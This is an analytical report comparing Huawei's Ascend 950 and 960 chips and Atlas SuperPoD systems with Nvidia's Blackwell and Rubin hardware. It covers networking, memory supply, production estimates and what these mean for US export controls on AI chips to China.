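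He also said the Atlas 950 would beat the NVL576, Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra rack, in every respect. Its lead in FP4 would be narrow, at 16 EFLOPS against 14.4 for the NVL576, based on Nvidia's inference figure for the rack's 144 packages.

Cost can only be estimated. At the $20,000 per 950DT that Epoch AI assumed, the chips for one full SuperPoD would cost $164 million. Matching its FP8 speed would take about 1,640 Nvidia B300s, which would cost $66 million at $40,000 each. China Mobile's purchases suggest that the assumed Huawei price is reasonable. 中财网's *华为昇腾超节点规模商用 国产算力进入系统级优化时代* (2026) reports that the company's two tenders covered more than 72,000 Ascend cards for 11.7 billion yuan, or about $24,000 a card, though it doesn't give the generation and the price may include servers. Nvidia's lower cost is of limited use to Chinese buyers, who cannot freely import the B300.

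Huawei's speech gave no power figure, but the company later said that a new kind of optical link would save more than 550 kilowatts in its revised Atlas 960 SuperPoD, which has 4,096 chips. The 72 chips in a Rubin rack draw at most about 166 kilowatts, so that saving alone would power the chips in three Rubin racks. Together, those three racks have nearly half the FP8 speed of the whole Atlas 960.

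### Two ways to build the network

Inside Nvidia's rack, copper cables connect every chip to a shared set of switches. A Blackwell chip can send 0.9 TB/s to the other 71 chips and receive 0.9 TB/s at the same time. The network is non-blocking, meaning the switches have enough capacity for all 72 chips to do this at once, whichever chips are communicating. Data leaving the rack travels over a slower network at 0.1 TB/s per chip, so programmers try to keep the heaviest exchanges within the rack.

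Copper limits the size of the rack because electrical signals at these speeds weaken quickly. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026) puts the practical limit at about a metre. Optical fibre reaches much further, but its components fail more often and use more power. Huawei says it has extended the range beyond 200 metres, and that its links detect a fault and switch paths within about 100 nanoseconds, without disrupting programs.

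UnifiedBus builds up the Atlas 950 in stages:

1. Electrical links join 64 Ascend chips and 16 general-purpose processors in one cabinet.
2. Optical links join 16 cabinets into a group of 1,024 chips.
3. A further layer of switches joins eight groups, for 8,192 chips.

Neighbouring chips have short, direct connections, but data for a distant chip crosses several shared links, any of which may be congested. Huawei's previous system, which had 384 chips, was non-blocking, but Epoch AI argues that the company cannot achieve this with thousands of chips.

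Nvidia's advertised bandwidths count traffic in both directions, and Huawei's appear to as well. Xu described the 950's 2 TB/s as 2.5 times the 910C's rate, which fits the 910C's two-way total of 0.8 TB/s rather than the 0.4 it moves each way. Halving the advertised figures gives one-way rates of 1 TB/s for the Ascend 950, 1.1 for the 960, 0.9 for Blackwell and 1.8 for Rubin. Huawei's figure is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and the data may reach a distant chip more slowly.

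The number of optical modules gives a rough idea of how much bandwidth drops between cabinets. The 1,024-chip system contains more than 4,000 of them, according to 快科技's *撑起万亿大模型！华为昇腾950超节点获全球顶级大奖* (2026). If each carries 800 gigabits a second (0.1 TB/s), a common speed, they can move about 400 TB/s out of the cabinets. The chips can send about 1,000 TB/s, so at most two-fifths of the traffic could leave its cabinet at once. That would still be about 0.4 TB/s per chip, four times what a Blackwell chip gets outside its rack.

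Huawei could settle the matter by publishing two figures that Epoch AI found missing: the bandwidth between any given pair of chips, and the bisection bandwidth, which is the rate at which one half of the machine can send data to the other half.

### The work that suits a SuperPoD

Large systems help most with mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts. A router sends each token to only a few of them, so the model needs a lot of memory but does relatively little arithmetic per token. Different chips can hold different experts, which is called expert parallelism.

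A group of 1,024 Ascend 950DTs can read a large model's weights faster than one Rubin rack, despite having slightly less arithmetic speed in total. A mixture-of-experts model with 5 trillion parameters stored in FP4 fills about 2.5 TB. Spread evenly, that is 35 GB on each Rubin or 2.4 GB on each Ascend. When the system serves many users, nearly every expert is in use, so each chip has to read its whole share for every decode step. A Rubin takes 1.6 milliseconds to do that at 22 TB/s. An Ascend takes 0.6 milliseconds at 4 TB/s because its share is much smaller.

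Communication between chips reduces that gain. At every layer, each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. Huawei gives a round-trip delay of 3 microseconds, which adds up to at least 0.18 milliseconds per token in a model with 60 layers. Huawei would still be ahead, at about 0.8 milliseconds per token compared with 1.6 milliseconds plus a probably smaller communication delay for Nvidia. Link bandwidth may matter little here, since Epoch AI cites a Huawei figure that 96% of the messages in this kind of work are only two bytes long. The number of messages a chip can handle each second matters more.

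This is close to a best case for Huawei. It ignores congestion and assumes that tokens are spread evenly over the experts, but in practice a popular expert can keep a thousand chips waiting. It also depends on the 950DT, because the cheaper 950PR, with 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, would need 1.5 milliseconds to read its share, leaving almost no advantage. In prefill, where arithmetic is the limit, 1,024 Ascends have no advantage over the rack.

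A SuperPoD can make up for slow memory more easily than for slow arithmetic. Nvidia's lead in memory bandwidth per chip is about fivefold, so Huawei can match it with about five chips for each of Nvidia's. Huawei needs 17 to match Nvidia's lead in arithmetic, which means building and powering a much larger machine.

### Training on hundreds of thousands of chips

Training puts more strain on the network because the chips have to synchronize each update to the model. At the September 2026 launch, Huawei's David Wang said that communication takes more than 40% of training time in clusters built from ordinary servers. *首个采用NPO的昇腾960超节点来了！华为新款AI芯片将提前推出* (黄, 2026) also reports a Huawei simulation of 100,000 chips, in which grouping them into SuperPoDs of about 4,000, instead of servers of eight, multiplied the share of peak speed they achieved by 2.75.

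Those two numbers are hard to reconcile unless "more than 40%" means much more than 40%. Eliminating 40% of the running time would make the work only 1.67 times as fast, and making it 2.75 times as fast would require eliminating 64%. The baseline is also easy to beat, since it joins only eight chips and Nvidia's current systems join 72. For the Atlas 950 itself, 快科技 reports a utilisation of 45%, or 1.8 times the industry average, but gives no model or test conditions.

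Huawei calls the design behind these machines the Peerium Computing Architecture, and its announcement names three elements (Huawei, 2026). Peer interconnect lets processors, memory and storage communicate directly, without a general-purpose processor directing the traffic. Unified memory addressing lets one chip read memory elsewhere in the machine as part of a single address space. This makes the machine easier to program, but data from a distant cabinet still takes longer to arrive. The third element is a nested form of "bulk synchronous parallel" computing, an established scheme in which processors work separately, exchange results and wait for one another before the next round. Nesting presumably allows small groups to synchronise often and the whole machine only rarely, which would suit a network that is fastest between neighbours.

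More chips also mean more breakdowns. 陶 cites the training of Meta's Llama 3.1, in which a cluster of 16,000 chips had 419 interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 256,000 Ascend 950s would stop about every 12 minutes, while a Rubin cluster of about 14,600 chips, with the same FP8 speed, would stop about seven times a day. Fault switching is meant to prevent many of these stops in Huawei's cluster, so Huawei's actual rate could be far lower.

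### What Huawei has built so far

| System | Plan of September 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 chips | 1,024 chips, in commercial use |
| Atlas 950 SuperCluster | More than 520,000 chips | 256,000 chips, in deployment and testing when last reported |
| Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 chips, 30 EFLOPS in FP8 | 4,096 chips, 8 EFLOPS in FP8, in testing when last reported |
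| Atlas 960 SuperCluster | More than 1 million chips | Design limit of 512,000, or 1 million with a different network layout |

The 1,024-chip machine that Huawei showed in July 2026 filled 16 compute cabinets. 凤凰网科技's *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026) described it as expandable to 8,192 chips. Most later reports, including 快科技's in November, treat 1,024 as the full size, and the cloud service also uses 1,024-chip clusters. The larger version may still be possible in theory, but there is no sign that a customer has one. The 1,024-chip machine delivers 1 EFLOPS in FP8, a little less than a single Rubin rack.

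Huawei seems to have dropped the 15,488-chip version of the Atlas 960. 董 and 白 (2026), in *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, give the maximum as 4,096 chips, up from 1,024 in the previous generation, and 黄 gives the same size. The main evidence to the contrary is in Jin (2026), *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD*, which lists 15,488 chips in 220 racks. But these are the 2025 figures, and the same article also gives a limit of about 4,000 processors per SuperPoD. Huawei does not appear to have explained the change. The new version has about the FP8 speed originally planned for the Atlas 950, with half as many chips.

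The Ascend 960 supernode also uses near-packaged optics, which turn electrical signals into light a few centimetres from the chip. This shortens the copper path and saves power. Huawei says 5,500 of its Hi-ONE optical units replace 48,000 conventional modules. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives the second figure as 40,000, but the units' stated capacity of 7.2 terabits a second each fits 48,000 better.

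With the smaller design, Huawei could lose its lead in computing power per system, the one area where it was ahead. Nvidia now uses the name NVL576 for a system of 576 Rubin Ultra packages spread over several racks, which Epoch AI expects in 2028. Even at Epoch AI's cautious estimate of 38 PFLOPS per package, that system would reach 22 EFLOPS in FP4, compared with 16 EFLOPS for the Atlas 960. Huawei would need a SuperPoD built on the 970 to regain the lead.

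Huawei has halved the size of its SuperCluster to 256,000 chips. In a question-and-answer session summarised by Huawei (2026), a journalist asked whether this was the technical limit. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, said that the number matched the needs of Chinese laboratories planning models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters, and the power available at a single site. These reasons are sensible, but they applied equally when Huawei announced the larger cluster a year earlier.

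In the same session, Xu said that SuperPoDs with the 950DT were still being tested and that large-scale supply would begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The Ascend 950 SuperPoDs that Huawei described that day as in commercial use therefore probably contained the 950PR, which lacks the memory bandwidth that makes a large system attractive for decode.

A 1 billion yuan ($150 million) cluster of 950DT chips for foreign customers began operating in southern China in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reported that Huawei's Ascend 950 cloud service opened to overseas customers on 30 November, as planned.

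Huawei has more experience with the older 384-chip system. It had deployed more than 300 of these systems by September 2025, over 750 by July 2026 and over 1,000 by September 2026, so it can build and sell large connected machines.

When asked how Huawei would persuade Chinese developers to train on Ascend, Xu said that tests of the 950DT had gone well and that supply mattered more than persuasion. He defended less advanced chips by saying that Chinese buyers can at least count on getting them. But he also said that Huawei could not make enough to meet demand in China and was sending only small quantities abroad.

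## Huawei's own memory and the number of chips it can make

Huawei says it can sell more Ascend chips than it can make, and memory is the main limit on its output in 2026. In December 2024, the United States restricted exports of advanced HBM to China, which cut Huawei off from the leading makers, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Huawei responded in 2025 by planning two types of memory of its own.

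### What "in-house HBM" means

Xu described both the 950PR's HiBL 1.0 and the 950DT's HiZQ 2.0 as proprietary HBM. He said HiBL 1.0, the cheaper of the two, was more cost-effective than standard HBM3E and HBM4E. Headlines such as TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) repeated the claim that the memory was Huawei's own. That claim could mean that Huawei designs the memory, that Huawei manufactures it, or only that the chips no longer need foreign HBM.

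Huawei probably designs its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its engineers will present a custom HBM at a leading chip conference in February 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026). Their design has 4,096 data lines, four times as many as a standard HBM3 stack, and bonds five stacked wafers together. The title of their conference paper mentions neither HiBL nor HiZQ.

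The memory's manufacturer is unknown. Huawei has not disclosed where or how the memory is made, according to a Reuters report summarised in TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). As late as 25 November, Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year* (2026) described Huawei as shipping HBM from an unnamed source.

HiBL 1.0 may not be HBM in the usual sense. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper, slower memory used in phones. The 950PR has the same 128 GB of memory as the older 910C but half the bandwidth. A purported photograph of the chip shows the memory modules too far from the processor dies for HBM, which sits right beside the processor on a shared layer of silicon with thousands of short wires connecting the two. The 950PR also entered mass production when China made very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR. Epoch AI says the memory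 could instead be a custom hybrid from CXMT, China's largest memory maker.

The Atlas 350 card, which is on sale, supports this reading. Its 950PR has 112 GB of HiBL and 1.4 TB/s of bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026). Both figures are exactly seven-eighths of the full chip's, so one of eight identical modules may be missing or switched off. Each module would then hold 16 GB, the same as each of the 910C's HBM stacks, but supply 0.2 TB/s instead of 0.4 TB/s.

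HiZQ 2.0 looks like real HBM. Huawei's documentation lists four stacks for the 950DT, so its total bandwidth of 4 TB/s works out to 1 TB/s per stack, faster than standard HBM3. The documentation also lists a 96 GB version with the same bandwidth. Epoch AI infers that this version uses stacks of eight memory dies instead of twelve, which would be easier for a Chinese supplier to make.

In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, while a 950PR card cost just over 80,000 yuan, according to TrendForce. The two cards contain the same processor die, so most of the price difference probably reflects the memory and its scarcity. At $20,000, the 950DT matched or beat Nvidia's B300 on bandwidth per dollar, but with the 950DT at $37,000, the B300 offers 1.4 to 1.9 times as much.

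A teardown could confirm where the 950's memory comes from, but nobody appears to have published one. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reports that a teardown of the previous chip found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

### China's supply of HBM

If HiZQ 2.0 is real HBM, it must come from Chinese factories or smugglers. Epoch AI names CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, as the likely domestic suppliers.

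Reports from 2026 describe slow progress at CXMT. In January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) said technical barriers and requirements to use Chinese equipment and materials were delaying mass production of CXMT's HBM3. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT had aimed to launch HBM3 in the first half of the year but had not yet placed orders for mass production. By September, CXMT had begun making the newer HBM3E on a small scale and planned a large expansion for 2027. In late November, Downing wrote that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume.

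LPDDR is easier to get. CXMT announced in September that it was mass-producing a new generation of memory, including two higher-capacity LPDDR5X chips (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum*).

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output from how many chips each source of memory could support. It then converted the result into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total peak speed. For chips that run FP8, it divided their dense FP8 speed by the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS, so an Ascend 950 counts as 0.51 of an H100. The 910C has no native FP8, so Epoch AI compared 16-bit speeds. Xu's figure of 300 PFLOPS for a system of 384 chips gives 781 TFLOPS per chip, or 0.79 of the H100's 989.

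| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | LPDDR or similar | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's share is just under 4%. Epoch AI puts the upper limit at 6%.

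The 950PR figure is a production target reported in the press, not a count of finished chips. The total matches the 1.5 million chips that The Wall Street Journal reported Huawei expected to ship in 2026, but that is also a company forecast.

Chinese firms bought about 13 million 16 GB memory stacks before the December 2024 controls. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 166 million GB, and had used 122 million GB by the end of 2025. The remaining 45 million GB would be enough for 280,000 working 910Cs if a fifth of chips fail in packaging. If Huawei got 70% of the stacks instead, the remainder would be enough for only about 150,000.

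Epoch AI attributes the other 150,000 910Cs and 80,000 of the 950DTs to smuggled memory, an estimate it calls highly speculative. It assumed that the unusually high revenue of two distributors suspected of supplying China came from smuggled memory, and converted that revenue into gigabytes at $15 per GB. Reuters' sources say that HBM on China's grey market costs several times the normal price. At $30 per GB, the same revenue would represent half as much memory.

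The figure of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM now looks optimistic for 2026. Those chips would need nearly a million HBM stacks, and the Chinese industry was not yet producing HBM in volume in late November. Xu also expected large-scale 950DT supply only around the turn of the year. Without the 240,000 chips, Huawei's total would fall to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's.

Nvidia's total could also be too high. It averages 3.9 H100-equivalents per chip. A B300 counts as about 2.5 and a Rubin as 8.8, so roughly a fifth of Nvidia's chips would have to be Rubins to reach that average. If no Rubins had shipped by the end of the year, Nvidia's total would be about 15 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's share about 6%.

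Huawei does somewhat better on memory bandwidth. Its 1.5 million chips together have about as much bandwidth as 1.15 million H100s, or nearly 6% of the total that Epoch AI's figures imply for Nvidia.

### The Council on Foreign Relations' two scenarios

Chris McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations appeared in December 2025, before most of this evidence. He started from published estimates of Huawei's output, which for 2025 ranged from 200,000 AI chips (the US Commerce Department's figure for all of China) to 400,000 (the top of the range given by people familiar with Huawei's plans). His median case uses 400,000 for 2025, and his high case is twice the median case in every year.

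| Year | Huawei, median case | Huawei, high case | Nvidia | Huawei's share, high case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 910Cs | 800,000 910Cs | 4.5 million | 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million, half 910Cs and half 950s | 2 million, same mix | 6.75 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million 950s | 4 million 950s | 10.1 million | 2% |

The shares compare TPP summed over all the chips. In the median case, the shares are about half as large and fall to 1% in 2027. Huawei's share falls even though its output grows fivefold, because McGuire expects Nvidia to double its volume while moving from Blackwell to Rubin.

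Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, the same as McGuire's high figure, though some of them were older and slower than the 910C. Its figure for 2026, 1.5 million, is halfway between his low and high cases.

The 2027 row is out of date, because McGuire assumed that Huawei would make only 950s that year. The 960DT, now due in the first quarter, is twice as fast. If it replaced every 950 from January, Huawei's share would double, to 4% in the high case and 2% in the median case. The 960PR could add a little more, because its FP4 speed gives it four times the 950's TPP. If the 960PR made up all of Huawei's output in the last quarter, the high case would reach about 5%.

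Even 4% is unrealistic while HBM is scarce. The 960DT has twice as much memory as the full 950DT and three times as much as the 96 GB version. A fixed supply of HBM would therefore be enough for only half or a third as many 960DTs, and Huawei's total computing power would stay the same or fall. The earlier launch gives customers a better chip sooner without increasing China's memory supply.

McGuire calculated that even in the high case, Huawei could make only about 600 SuperPoDs of 8,192 chips by the end of 2027, while Nvidia made almost 300,000 racks. The same chips would fill about 4,900 of the 1,024-chip SuperPoDs that Huawei sells, each a little slower than one Rubin rack.

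The 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would fill 39 of the large systems or about 310 of the small ones. DeepSeek could take half of them. It plans to install at least 160,000 at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

### From a shortage of memory to a shortage of speed

Because stockpiles run out and smuggling is hard to scale up, Epoch AI also modelled how many chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. The model relies on a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 100,000 in 2028. It assumes Huawei will get 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chipmakers compete for it.

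The table shows how many times larger Nvidia's figure is than Huawei's.

| Nvidia ÷ Huawei, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Computing power per GB of HBM | 2.7 | 9 |
| Total computing power | about 200 | about 100 |
| Bandwidth per GB of HBM | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| Total bandwidth | 71 | 32 |

Total computing power is usable HBM multiplied by computing power per GB, and total bandwidth is usable HBM multiplied by bandwidth per GB. The 200-fold gap is larger than the 26-fold gap in Epoch AI's main 2026 estimate because the 200-fold figure includes only the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, not the other 1.26 million.

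By 2028 Huawei would have much more memory but would get much less computing power from each gigabyte than Nvidia. Most of the change comes from Nvidia's move to Rubin and Rubin Ultra, but some comes from Huawei's own designs, since the 96 GB version of the 950DT has 96 GB per PFLOPS of FP8 and the 960DT has 144 GB. Huawei could put less memory on each chip, but it would then need more processor dies, and SMIC's capacity might become the limit.

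Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 3% of Nvidia's in total bandwidth, compared with 1% in computing power. Bandwidth matters most for decode.

The September 2026 revision could raise Huawei's 2028 total, mainly through the 960PR. This chip has 192 GB of memory and 2.4 TB/s of bandwidth, exactly the same ratio as the 950PR, so it probably uses the same kind of non-HBM memory. Before the revision, Epoch AI saw no sign in the roadmap that Huawei would use such memory again after the 950PR. If Huawei made 750,000 960PRs a year, they would add about 760,000 H100-equivalents to the roughly 1 million that Epoch AI expects from Chinese HBM in 2028. Huawei's share would still be under 2%.

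Epoch AI considered a scenario in which Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Huawei would still reach only 11% of Nvidia's output, and Epoch AI called the scenario implausible.

In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, China makes 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026, which would let Huawei produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That is 12 to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to produce in 2028. Epoch AI guessed the Ascend 980's specifications before Huawei announced them. It was right about the 384 GB of memory, but the announced FP8 speed of 7.2 PFLOPS is 10% below the 8 PFLOPS the scenario implies, so the range should be slightly lower.

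### What the figures mean for export controls

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the decision rested partly on a fear that Huawei was becoming a viable competitor, which would make the controls less useful. McGuire argued instead that Huawei's low output shows the controls are working and that Washington should keep them. He estimated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

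Epoch AI's figures support the scale of that claim. Three million H200s have the same peak speed as 3 million H100s, more than three times Huawei's estimated output for 2026. The roadmap revision makes McGuire's dates less certain. In his high case, 4 million 960DTs would exceed the 3 million H200s in TPP as early as 2027, but only if Huawei could obtain more than a billion gigabytes of HBM, about seven times the stockpile it is thought to have started with.

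Huawei's leaders present the company as already a serious rival. Guo Ping, who chairs its supervisory board, told new employees in September 2026 that Huawei was "closing the gap by innovating chip architectures", according to The Straits Times. In October, 界面新闻's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达* (2026) reported Xu as saying that Ascend had passed Nvidia in market share in China. Charlie Chan, a Morgan Stanley analyst, also wrote that better packaging, networks and software were narrowing the effective gap.

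Xu's claim is compatible with McGuire's figures. Nvidia cannot sell its best chips directly in China, so Huawei can lead that market with a small fraction of Nvidia's worldwide output. Because Huawei already sells all the chips it can make, imported H200s would for now mostly add to China's computing power rather than replace Ascend chips.

The case for selling H200s is stronger over the longer term. A shortage of Nvidia chips pushes Chinese developers onto Ascend, where they find faults and improve the software, and Nvidia could lose some of them for good. Huawei says that more than 5,000 developers a month now contribute to CANN, its programming tools, and that 61% of them work outside the company (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场*). Epoch AI expects this feedback to help Huawei, but thinks it is at an early stage and that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.
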